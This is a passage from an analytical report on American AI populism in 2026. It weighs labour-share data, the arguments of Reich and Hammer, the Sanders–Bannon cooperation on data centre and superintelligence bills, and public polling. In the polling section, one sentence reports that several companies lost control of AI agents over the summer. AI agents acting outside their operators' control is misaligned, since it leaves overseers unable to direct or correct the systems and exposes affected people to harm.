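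Tariffs also complicate the labour share figures. When a company pays a tariff, the money counts towards the value of output but goes to the government rather than to workers or owners. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, removed such taxes from the calculation in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026). On his measure, the labour share fell from 69 to 61 per cent between 2000 and 2022 and has not fallen since ChatGPT appeared. His data end in the first quarter of 2026, just before the sharp drop that Reich cites.

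The New York Fed economists also doubt that the latest decline is a new phenomenon. They found that the labour share had fallen 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level, following a path similar to those of earlier recoveries. Nearly all the change came from lower labour shares within industries, and very little from a shift towards industries that employ fewer people. Their charts end in 2025, so they too exclude the lows of 2026.

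The labour share is good evidence for Reich's claim that workers have been getting less of what the economy produces, but it does little to show that AI is responsible.

### Whether AI has reduced jobs or wages

Reich writes that AI is "on the way" to reducing jobs and wages, so he could be right even if little has happened yet. National figures show a weak labour market but no collapse. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output in nonfarm business grew by 2.5 per cent while hours worked grew by only 0.2 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hourly pay rose by 3.7 per cent but fell by 0.1 per cent after adjusting for inflation.

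Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website, found a similar pattern in May, with productivity up 2.9 per cent on a year earlier and hiring muted. One possible reason is that AI now does work that companies would once have hired people to do. But Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record-low labour share largely predate the AI boom. Her article attributes them to a decade of automation, capital spending and companies pulling back after hiring too many people following the pandemic.

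Announced layoffs point more directly to AI. Employers announced 300,749 job cuts in the first four months of 2026 and blamed AI for 49,135 of them, or about 16 per cent, according to AllMind's *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate profits soar*, an automated summary of a World Socialist Web Site article. But the count relies on the reasons employers gave. A company with falling sales may blame AI to appear more efficient to investors, while another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of a backlash. The count also leaves out jobs that companies never advertised.

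AI is also supporting some jobs. Roytburg reports that data centres are keeping construction and manufacturing busy, and that a Chicago manager told the Federal Reserve the industry would otherwise be in recession. These jobs may not last once the data centres are built.

None of this evidence can isolate the effect of AI, because interest rates, tariffs and oil prices were also affecting employers. A stronger study would compare workers whose tasks AI can do with similar workers whose tasks it can't, following both groups from before the technology arrived. It could also find losses that don't show up in national totals, for instance among young programmers. For now, the figures are consistent with AI having some effect on hiring, but they don't show that it has lowered employment or pay nationally.

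The case for Reich's forecast is more theoretical. Prakken explains it through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with capital when capital gets cheaper. If the elasticity is one, a 10 per cent fall in the price of capital relative to wages leads firms to use about 10 per cent more capital per worker. The two changes cancel out, so labour's share of income stays the same, as it roughly did for decades after the Second World War.

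AI agents could break that pattern because in some jobs they are close to perfect substitutes for people, which pushes the elasticity above one. If the elasticity were two, and labour began with 60 per cent of income and capital with 40, halving the relative price of capital would lead firms to use four times as much of it per worker. Capital's income relative to labour's would double, and labour's share would drop to about 43 per cent. Real economies are unlikely to change this abruptly, but cheap AI could reduce the labour share in the same way even while total income grew. Prakken calls a falling labour share the surest marker that businesses are adopting AI agents, though by his own measure it had not started to fall.

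Others also expect owners to gain most. McGeever (2026) argues in *US workers’ share of GDP at an all-time low* that the savings from AI are more likely to go to companies and shareholders than to workers. Daco sees no limit to how far the labour share could fall as long as a few firms keep capturing the gains. But Roytburg points out that although a few technology companies profited first in the 1990s, cheaper software quickly spread through the economy and wage growth followed. AI may not follow the same course.

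Reich expects worse because of the speed of the change. He wrote in June that AI would create some new jobs but that the "tsunami" was coming too quickly for this to be like earlier changes (Reich 2026, *How Do We Deal With the Inevitable Loss of Good Jobs*). He doesn't think mass impoverishment is inevitable, though, and wrote in February that AI would make most people poorer "unless its productivity gains are allocated fairly" (Reich 2026, *AI and the Coming Jobless Economy*). Paul Krugman, another liberal economist, likewise expects America's existing concentration of wealth to steer AI in destructive directions. If they are right, the result depends heavily on politics, which is why Reich cares where the anger is directed.

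### Whether both parties spared their donors

Reich says the parties "largely" avoided criticising corporate elites, and he exempts Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez and "a few others", presumably including Elizabeth Warren. In *Why We Need to Tax AI*, released by her Senate office in May 2026, Warren described an economy that "funnels wealth to the ultra-rich" and called for a tax on AI. Two of these three have run for president, so the exceptions include some of the best-known Democrats in the country. Reich's premise is more convincing as a claim about party leaders' priorities than about what Democrats have been willing to say.

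The change Reich describes is easier to see among Republicans. Bannon's attacks on "oligarchs" and the campaign against "corporate welfare" for data centres in Michigan both came from the right, while Trump and much of his party remained friendly to the industry. The party has therefore split over the industry, but saying that it has turned on its donors would be an exaggeration.

Reich also implies that campaign money kept politicians quiet when he writes that they do not bite the hands that feed them. That may well be true of some, but others could have held back because they thought a strong technology industry was good for the country, or because they feared losing to China. Politicians may now be attacking AI companies because it works. The New Statesman observed that Sanders knows technology billionaires make good political targets. These explanations for the earlier silence and the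 current attacks do not require voters to have noticed the labour share.

### The moral panic objection

Josh Hammer, a conservative columnist, agrees with Reich that politicians are turning anger on AI but thinks they should resist it. His column, *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), ran in The Patriot Post three days after the assembly. He argues that both parties were unpopular before the midterm elections and needed a scapegoat, and that the industry's leaders made themselves an easy one by telling the public that their product would take people's jobs and might end humanity. Hammer calls the result a "baseless moral panic" and says leaders should call it that too, as he thinks Trump did in effect when he called it a "hoax".

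Hammer supports his position by quoting Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century British statesman, who held that a representative owes voters his judgement and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. Majorities have supported terrible things, including eugenics and forced sterilisation, so the popularity of a cause doesn't make it right. Hammer accepts some criticism of AI. He agrees that a chatbot should not tell a troubled teenager how to harm herself, and he calls a dose of populism "vital". He mainly objects to the fear of extinction and the opposition to data centres, which he calls "silly and misplaced".

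Some of his evidence is weak. To show how suddenly opinion changed, he compares a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI had the potential to "destroy humanity" with a December 2025 poll that found them evenly divided over data centres. These are different questions, and a person could have held the same views on both throughout, so the comparison does not show a sudden panic. Calling the fear a panic also assumes that it is unfounded, but AI executives and some leading researchers say they share it.

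Economic figures cited by Bernstein and Ip also count against Hammer's argument, although neither was responding to him. Workers' share of output is at a record low, real pay has stagnated and profits have soared. People angry about this are responding to something that has happened, unlike the accusers in the Salem witch trials, to whom Hammer compares them. Bernstein also thinks the forces behind the decline in workers' share are working against most workers and are unlikely to reverse soon. If so, telling voters to calm down would leave the cause of their anger in place.

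But this reply defends the grievance, not the choice of AI as its target. Three-quarters of the fall in the labour share took place before 2018. If voters blame AI for decades of lost income, they are largely blaming it for harm that others caused, and Hammer's word "scapegoat" fits quite well. Stopping every data centre tomorrow would not restore what workers lost between 2000 and 2017 or remove the causes of that loss.

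Reich can answer that "Exhibit A" means the clearest example of a problem rather than its origin, a description that fits AI better. Daco thinks AI has so far concentrated gains further, and the firms that own it are planning for much more. People can reasonably object to that before the losses appear in national statistics, just as a town may oppose a factory before it pollutes the river. Burke's principle is compatible with this objection, since a representative using his own judgement might conclude that AI needs strict limits. Hammer and Reich therefore disagree more about how likely AI is to do the harm people fear than about whether leaders should follow the crowd.

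## Whether Sanders and Bannon form a political alliance

In *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, which NPR published on the morning of the assembly, Javaid and Huo (2026) called the pairing a sign that worries about AI are "upending political alliances". They added that the two men's policy proposals "are far apart". Both statements can be true, because existing alliances can break up without Sanders and Bannon forming a new one.

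Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* describes two disputes over data centres, one within each party. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium on data centres, for one year, and a fellow Democrat, the progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez, began touring the state to press her to go further. On the right, activists from the Tea Party, the anti-tax movement that reshaped the Republican Party after 2009, protested against the data centres that Trump wants built. Neither dispute required cooperation between the parties to start.

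Other coverage came closer to describing a partnership. The day before the assembly, Curi (2026) wrote in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* that the men would "join forces". In the Bloomberg report *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) called them "unlikely allies". The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article of 3 September, said Bannon had "partnered" with Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez.

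### Agreement, convergence and alliance

People agree on a danger when they say publicly that the same thing could do serious harm, so their public statements are enough to show this. They share a demand only if a single law or order would satisfy them both. Evidence of an alliance would be a bill that both sides helped write, a campaign with shared staff or money, or a compromise that one side accepted to keep working with the other.

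Sanders and Bannon agree that AI is dangerous. Both warned the assembly of potentially catastrophic risks, according to Shepard and Birnbaum, and Bannon praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk". Bannon acknowledged that they held "a quite different opinion" of Trump and said they were trying to rise above partisanship. According to The Jerusalem Post, both camps worry about electricity and water use, job losses and surveillance, and both distrust big technology companies.

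Sanders raised more concerns than Bannon. In his assembly speech, which In These Times published on 17 September as *Bernie Sanders on Why Superintelligent AI Is an Existential Threat*, he also worried about young people who depend on chatbots for emotional support, falling reading scores, deepfakes that make it hard to tell truth from fiction, and AI-made viruses that could cause a pandemic. Bannon's economic complaint was that the companies wanted to "socialize all the risk", including through future bailouts, and "keep all the upside".

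### What each man wants

The table compares their positions on the main questions.

| Question | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Congress, by creating a new department | Trump, by executive action |
| Superintelligence | Permanent ban | Signed FLI's call for a prohibition |
| Other advanced AI | Pause until federal safety rules exist | Tougher rules, after cutting the industry off from China |
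| New data centres | Moratorium | Supports Sanders's moratorium |
| China | Treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | No access to American chips or technology |
| Ownership | Public holds stock and appoints half of each board | Attacks the companies for keeping the profits |

Sanders and Bannon come closest on data centres. In March, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that would ban their construction "until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation", as quoted by Understanding AI. Bannon has publicly backed the bill. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had not seen any issue in modern American life do more to unite different parts of the country "at the populist level". Sanders thought that many people on the right shared his concerns.

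This is convergence in the full sense, because a single law would give both men what they asked for. However, the moratorium would end when Congress passed a comprehensive AI law, and they have not agreed on its contents. Sanders might agree to lift the ban in exchange for a new regulator, while Bannon might insist on measures against China. They could easily fall out just as the moratorium began to work.

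Both also oppose building superintelligence. The FLI statement that Bannon signed called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that the technology was safe and the public strongly supported it. On 23 September, Sanders and Casar unveiled a bill to ban it permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

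This definition is broader than the usual one. Under it, a system that merely equalled people across many fields would be illegal, and companies might end up in court over whether some current models already qualify. Bannon's signature on a general statement is therefore weak evidence that he would accept this bill.

The rest of the bill would give the federal government far more power over the industry. It would pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. People who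 broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

Bannon prefers executive action, which couldn't achieve much of this. A president can restrict exports or set conditions for federal contracts by order, but he can't create a cabinet department, a new crime or a tax on company stock without Congress. The next president could also cancel those orders. Bannon wanted to avoid Congress because legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while", and he was probably right. Shepard and Birnbaum reported that the House was about to leave Washington until after the November elections and that the short session afterwards would focus on the Pentagon's budget.

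But Trump seemed no more likely to act. The day before the assembly, he had dismissed fears for humanity's survival as "a hoax", and a week later he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He had just refused the kind of action Bannon was asking him to take, and Republican leaders in Congress, where Sanders was seeking action, had done much the same.

Sanders and Bannon disagree over China, but they could plausibly support the same restriction on chips. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Sanders, in an interview with the Associated Press, compared the treaty he wants with the nuclear agreement that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", reached with Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan negotiated while the United States and its allies were restricting sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc,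 so a country can bargain with a rival while limiting that rival's access to technology. The summary of Sanders's bill lists export controls among the tools for preventing superintelligence abroad.

But they would want it for different purposes. Sanders wants to stop everyone from building superintelligence, including American companies. Bannon wants China to have "no free ride off American technology", as Curi reported, and would presumably still want that if China stopped its most dangerous work. A treaty would also need a way for each country to check on the other's work, and it is hard to see how inspectors could do that under a "quarantine" of the entire industry.

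Sanders and Bannon disagree more about ownership. In June Sanders introduced a bill to create a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, through a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The companies would pay in shares rather than cash, as Common Dreams explained, so the public would become a major shareholder. According to NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, the fund could send every American $1,000. The public would also get half the seats on each company's board, which Sanders thinks would let its representatives refuse harmful projects.

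Sanders justifies the plan on the grounds that companies trained their models on centuries of human knowledge and writing. He regards that material as a public resource, so he thinks the public should share in the wealth it produces. Bannon expressed a similar grievance when he spoke of the companies keeping "all the upside", but he was accusing their chief executives of exploiting a crisis and did not call for the government to take half of the companies' stock.

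Reich's phrase "a stop to AI" fits only the moratorium, and even that would block new data centers while letting models keep running in existing ones. Casar said the superintelligence bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". Sanders's wealth fund depends on AI companies continuing to earn money, and Bannon's plan to keep American technology out of Chinese hands assumes there will be American technology worth protecting.

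### Organisations that recruited from both sides

The March declaration had signers from both camps. Bannon signed it, according to The Verge, and so did Progressive Democrats of America. FLI's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), presented the signers as a broad coalition and spoke of an "emerging pro-human movement". The signers had agreed on principles, which goes further than agreeing on a danger, but signing did not oblige them to support one another's bills.

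Groups that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* did not always support Sanders's bill. The Alliance for Secure AI is among the declaration's listed endorsers. Its chief executive, the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for taking superintelligence seriously, but he declined to endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach". He withheld support for this domestic plan even though he was closer to Sanders than to Bannon on diplomacy with China, having urged Trump and Xi three weeks earlier to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal on AI.

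The campaign group Ekō set out to gather a million names for the declaration. Its petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, is more openly populist than the declaration's principles. In it, Ekō accuses "tech billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" of infiltrating government to avoid regulation, and says that AI belongs to everyone because it was built on shared human knowledge. Sanders makes the same argument for his wealth fund. A conservative who endorsed the declaration to protect family life might not have signed the petition.

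Humans First, a group that appeared in late February, came closer to being an alliance of Sanders's and Bannon's supporters. Joe Allen, a correspondent on Bannon's podcast for five years, left to help start it. Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump and an early Tea Party leader, recruited conservatives, while Alexander McCoy recruited on the left. Spitfire News reported that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, had incubated the group before it became independent.

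Humans First went on tour in March and had held nine town halls that month by the time Spitfire News reported on one in a Manhattan church, which drew more than fifty people. The audience appeared to lean liberal, and someone mentioned Sanders. The three organisers who spoke all had backgrounds on the left, and Allen sat at the back. The organisers asked politicians to pledge to refuse money from 11 technology companies and their largest investors. McCoy told the meeting, "Let's fight it out on other issues", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

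Conservatives were more prominent in Florida. Kremer led a group to the state House speaker's office to demand a vote on an AI bill proposed by Ron DeSantis that would require parental permission for children's accounts with companion chatbots. The state Senate had passed the bill, but the speaker said the House would not vote on it. The bill also exposed a disagreement that the tour had mostly avoided. Nearly everyone at the Manhattan meeting was worried about mass surveillance, and Spitfire News pointed out that checking children's ages would probably require adults to upload identity documents too.

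Humans First meets the definition of an alliance because it had shared staff, a common pledge and a joint tour. Its later difficulties show how such an alliance can alienate conservatives. Axios reported that the group, chaired by Kremer, described itself as a grassroots conservative organisation that wanted an "America First AI policy". Conservative outlets were disavowing it, and critics accused it of being a fake grassroots group aligned with the left. Liberals with anti-Trump signs had come to its data centre protests.

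Chris Barron, the spokesman for Humans First, replied that Trump's movement had grown by winning over people who had not been Republicans. That fairly answers the complaint about the signs, but it did not help the group with the president. A source told Axios that nobody in Humans First had any influence in the White House. Bannon's programme depends on persuading Trump, so a group that brings in liberals but loses the president's attention is of limited use to it.

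More than 50 organisations launched a more formal alliance, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, on the day of the assembly (Project Liberty, *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI*, 2026). Its five founders include Anthony Aguirre, who also co-founded FLI, and Frank McCourt, the investor who founded Project Liberty and attended the assembly. The coalition has executives and a steering committee, and plans to coordinate policy, test campaign messages and design safer AI systems.

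The Pro-Human AI Coalition has a similar name, but it is not a coalition of Sanders's and Bannon's followers, and neither man is among its founders. The members it names include the Atlantic Council, Aspen Digital and an AI governance programme at the University of Oxford. Such bodies can produce research and draft laws, but they have few voters to mobilise. The coalition also wants to work with "countries beyond US and China", which neither man's plan includes.

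The largest street protest after the assembly came from the left. On 20 October, activists in 50 American cities and college campuses walked out to demand a freeze on AI development, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). The organiser was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had launched in August. About two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Dozens of students protested at the State University of New York's Purchase College, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026).

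If the other sites drew similar numbers, the national total would have been between 1,000 and 2,000 people. Two local counts are a poor basis for an estimate, and the rallies in Los Angeles or New York City may have been much bigger. Still, these are modest crowds for an issue said to be transforming American politics.

The 22 partners named in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include the Sunrise Movement, a climate group; National Nurses United, a union; and Schools Drop ICE, whose name refers to the federal agency that carries out deportations. Few of Bannon's followers would march for Schools Drop ICE's cause. Public Citizen, UltraViolet and Evitable are also partners, and had endorsed the March declaration. Two of the declaration's conservative endorsers, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, are not on the list, and neither is Humans First.

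Two weeks before the walkout, progressive groups had acted on their own. Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that Guardrails Action had warned politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation. An alliance with Bannon's side would have given that threat more weight in Republican districts. The principles the two sides endorsed in March did not lead to a joint campaign in the weeks before the election, when one would have been most useful.

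### Support in Congress

Congress is a good place to look for an alliance, because members must put their names to the bills they support. Despite Bannon's endorsement, Sanders's data centre moratorium had no cosponsors in the Senate by early September. Ocasio-Cortez's House version had the support of 14 members, all Democrats, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Republicans had a clear reason to stay away, since Trump had written that same week that communities without data centres would end up "backwards and poor". But the bill had also failed to attract other Democratic senators, so partisanship can't be the whole explanation. Many politicians who want lower electricity bills or better safety rules may think a national construction ban goes too far. Governors could restrict particular projects without supporting a national ban, as Greg Abbott, a Republican, did in Texas and Josh Shapiro,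 a Democrat, did in Pennsylvania.

The superintelligence bill also started with two progressive sponsors. Cappelletti reported that its other backers included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but neither he nor Roll Call named a Republican supporter at its launch. The bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress where Republicans held the majority and members had struggled to agree on much smaller measures. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said on the day of the assembly that Congress might need to impose some guardrails but "cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI".

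Republicans and Democrats have worked together on narrower AI bills, though Sanders and Bannon did not lead these efforts. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that developers submit their most advanced models to government testing before release. Two months later Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed that large companies report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor. Other joint proposals covered chip exports and the energy use of data centres. The Jerusalem Post noted that such measures had made progress, though none had become law by early September 2026.

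Surveillance may offer the next opportunity for an alliance, and the Republicans involved, unlike Bannon, can vote on bills. Progressives and libertarian Republicans have long agreed on limiting surveillance, and Axios reported that Casar was looking for common ground with libertarians in case Democrats won the House. He wanted to close loopholes that let brokers collect Americans' data through corporations. Republicans in Pennsylvania and West Virginia were already working with Democrats on state laws against the misuse of personal data.

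The two sides have had more success in stopping a law than in passing one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from Trump's budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. Sanders voted for the removal, which the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn had proposed, and Bannon had campaigned against the provision. A vote of 99 to 1 hardly needed an alliance between the two sides, and senators had many reasons for it, including defending their own states' laws. But blocking a proposal is easier than passing one, because its opponents can reject it for different reasons without agreeing on a replacement.

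### The campaign to audit the Federal Reserve

Sanders had already been part of a left–right coalition that passed a law. During the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, made enormous emergency loans without naming most of the borrowers. In 2009, Ron Paul, a libertarian Republican congressman from Texas, introduced a bill to let Congress's auditors examine the Federal Reserve's decisions. More than 300 of the 435 members of the House cosponsored it, and Sanders introduced a version in the Senate.

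Their motives were very different. Paul wanted to abolish the Federal Reserve, while Sanders was angry that a public institution had rescued Wall Street in secret. But an audit would give both of them what they wanted. In November 2009 Paul and Alan Grayson, a progressive Democrat from Florida, persuaded a House committee to add the audit to a large financial reform bill, in a vote of 43 to 26.

The Obama administration and the Federal Reserve objected that a full audit would put political pressure on interest-rate decisions. Sanders therefore narrowed his amendment to a single audit of the emergency lending. Paul thought this was too weak, but the Senate passed the amendment 96–0 in May 2010. Obama signed it into law that July as part of the Dodd–Frank Act, and the auditors published their findings the following year.

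Sanders and Bannon have some of the advantages that Sanders and Ron Paul had in their campaign to audit the Federal Reserve. They attack a small and wealthy group, as critics of the bank bailouts did, and the data centre moratorium gives them a demand they can both support for different reasons. But Paul was a member of Congress whose bill had hundreds of cosponsors, while Bannon is a podcast host, and no Republican legislator has taken up Sanders's bills as Sanders took up Paul's. The audit's supporters could also attach it to a major bill that was already moving through Congress and that the president wanted to sign, whereas Trump opposes the moratorium.

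The audit was also a much smaller request. It required the Federal Reserve to disclose what it had done, whereas a ban on superintelligence would stop some of the world's richest companies from building what they are spending billions to create. Those companies would fight a ban much harder than the Fed fought the audit. Hawley and Warner's proposal on layoffs is closer to the audit, since it would have companies provide information without restricting their products. Sanders and Bannon could both support it without settling their differences over China, ownership or Trump.

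## What polls show about opposition to AI and Big Tech

Sanders's bills had few backers in Congress in September 2026, but legislators might reconsider if enough voters wanted curbs on AI. Commentators often say that voters already do. Pollsters have got different answers when asking separately about dislike of AI, distrust of the companies that make it and hostility to "Big Tech", which many commentators treat as one feeling. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, distrust the people in charge of it and want the government to regulate it. Far fewer want to stop it, and hardly any choose a candidate because of it.

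In *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, an essay published in the magazine Compact two months before the assembly, Conti (2026) wrote that Americans' attitudes to AI "mostly range from ambivalence to horror". His evidence was a post on X about recent polling, and he took the mood as proof that Americans still love liberty. But many respondents may instead have been afraid for their jobs.

### Views of AI and of the people who run it

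*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, conducted the poll from 24 to 28 September. The center recruits its panel at random from American addresses, so people cannot volunteer, as they can for many online polls.

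People can want a technology to slow down without thinking it is bad. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53 per cent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and 34 per cent expected more good. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, which The Washington Times (2026) reported in March, found that 57 per cent thought the drawbacks of AI outweighed its benefits. But when NBC asked for an overall opinion of AI, only 46 per cent had a negative one, 26 per cent had a favourable one, and more than a quarter had neither. Whether a majority is "against AI" therefore depends on whether people have to weigh harm against good or may stay neutral.

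Quinnipiac's figure had barely changed since March, although several companies had lost control of AI agents over the summer. Fear of larger dangers may have grown more. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that, in a poll for The Economist taken from 18 to 21 September, concern about AI's risks was rising even as many Americans expected large benefits.

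People judge the executives more harshly than the technology. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 45 per cent had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 per cent had "not so much" and 3 per cent had a lot. CBS News reported that big majorities in its survey with YouGov thought the companies were promoting AI use to gain more power for themselves and to replace human workers. Two-thirds of respondents doubted that government policy would ensure people used AI appropriately, though Republicans were divided.

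Of the results in these polls, the answers about motives come closest to AI populism. In them, respondents accuse an elite but do not demand that the public decide what companies build. Many people who distrust Sam Altman might be content to have a regulator or a panel of scientists restrain him.

### Whether a majority opposes Big Tech

Quinnipiac's question about AI companies is weak evidence about Big Tech, because a respondent could distrust OpenAI's Sam Altman and still be happy with Amazon. Big Tech usually means Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Some of these firms are leading AI developers, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which dominate the news about AI, are much younger and do not run a retail business, a phone business or a social network.

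Frustration with AI and distrust of Big Tech are probably connected. At a Newsweek webinar a week after the midterm elections, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, linked frustration with AI to a longstanding distrust of the big technology companies, especially social media platforms (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). His view is plausible, but it is an expert's interpretation of the mood and not a measurement of it.

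"Oppose" is also too vague to test. It could mean distrusting the companies, wanting to break them up, or refusing to vote for anyone who takes their money, and each would need its own poll question. So it is fair to say that three-quarters of Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, but the AI polls don't show that a majority opposes Big Tech.

### Data centres

Opinion on data centres has changed faster than opinion on AI. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), published in August, describes a swing from cautious optimism to largely negative views. AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute surveyed 3,424 adults in July, using a mixture of randomly recruited panellists and online volunteers. About 6 in 10 supported limiting the number of new data centres, including most members of both parties, according to Ramakrishnan and Sanders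 (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. (This is the AP journalist Linley Sanders, not the senator.)

Polls about building data centres near people's homes show widely varying levels of opposition. In a Politico poll, 53 per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, compared with 33 per cent of Trump voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. Just before the midterms, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cited another poll in which 72 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their community.

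State polls help explain the difference. Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* reports that opponents of data centres outnumbered supporters by 55 per cent to 27 in Ohio, 51 to 30 in South Dakota and 47 to 24 in California. Nearly three in ten Californians took neither side. If pollsters pressed these people to choose, they might well find a majority opposed, rather than the plurality they would find by accepting "don't know" as an answer. Timing matters too, because candidates in both parties ran advertisements against data centres throughout the autumn.

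A Harvard analysis, the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, suggests that electricity bills, the usual explanation for this opposition, account for only part of it. People who expected data centres to raise power prices at first seemed much more likely to oppose them, but that link fell by about half after the analysis accounted for their views on pollution, jobs, growth and the quality of life in their community. Quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor. However, answers about quality of life may partly express a general dislike of the project, in which case they describe the opposition more than they explain it.

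Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard something similar in focus groups. Participants called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would be used to spy on people. When moderators explained that data centres keep services such as satellite navigation and Netflix running, participants replied that those services already worked and asked why more data centres were needed. Promising lower bills would not address most of these complaints.

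### Regulation or a pause

Rules for AI are more popular than any other position in these polls. Quinnipiac found in September that 86 per cent of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent were opposed. The question is fairly good because it includes a drawback, but it omits others that might worry people more, such as a weaker economy or a Chinese lead in AI.

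In a survey described in The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, 65 per cent of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8 per cent said it had done too much. Even among people who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43 per cent wanted more regulation. Respondents agreed less about who should write the rules, with 52 per cent preferring the federal government to the states.

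Support for stopping AI seems much lower, though polls differ. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30 per cent of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. But a survey published in October by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe.

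FLI campaigns for this kind of pause, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but the format alone may explain the gap. People who would prefer a slowdown may well accept a pause when a pollster asks only about that, because it is closer to what they want than carrying on as before. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose the slowdown itself. Together, the two groups make up 77 per cent, close to the nearly three-quarters who told FLI that they wanted slow and heavily regulated development. Both surveys therefore show that most people want slower development, but a politician who cites FLI's figure as support for a halt overstates how many people would choose one.

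*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of voters by the AI Policy Institute, which also campaigns for safety rules. Mandatory safety and security standards were the most popular proposal, and overriding the states' AI laws was the least popular. The institute calls the differences between the parties "negligible". One reason may be that it asked whether companies should build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down and keep them under control, a condition few voters of either party would oppose. Disagreement tends to appear when pollsters ask who should pay for that control or what the country should give up for it.

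Fear of extinction also varies with the wording. Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, taken between 29 May and 3 June, only 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). These results are compatible, since it is reasonable to worry about an unlikely disaster. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about AI agents acting by themselves.

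### How mentioning China changes the answer

Trump's main argument against a pause is that China would take the lead, so a poll that doesn't mention China may exaggerate support for slowing down. In 2024 America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, tested this by asking the same people the same question before and after raising the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 per cent.

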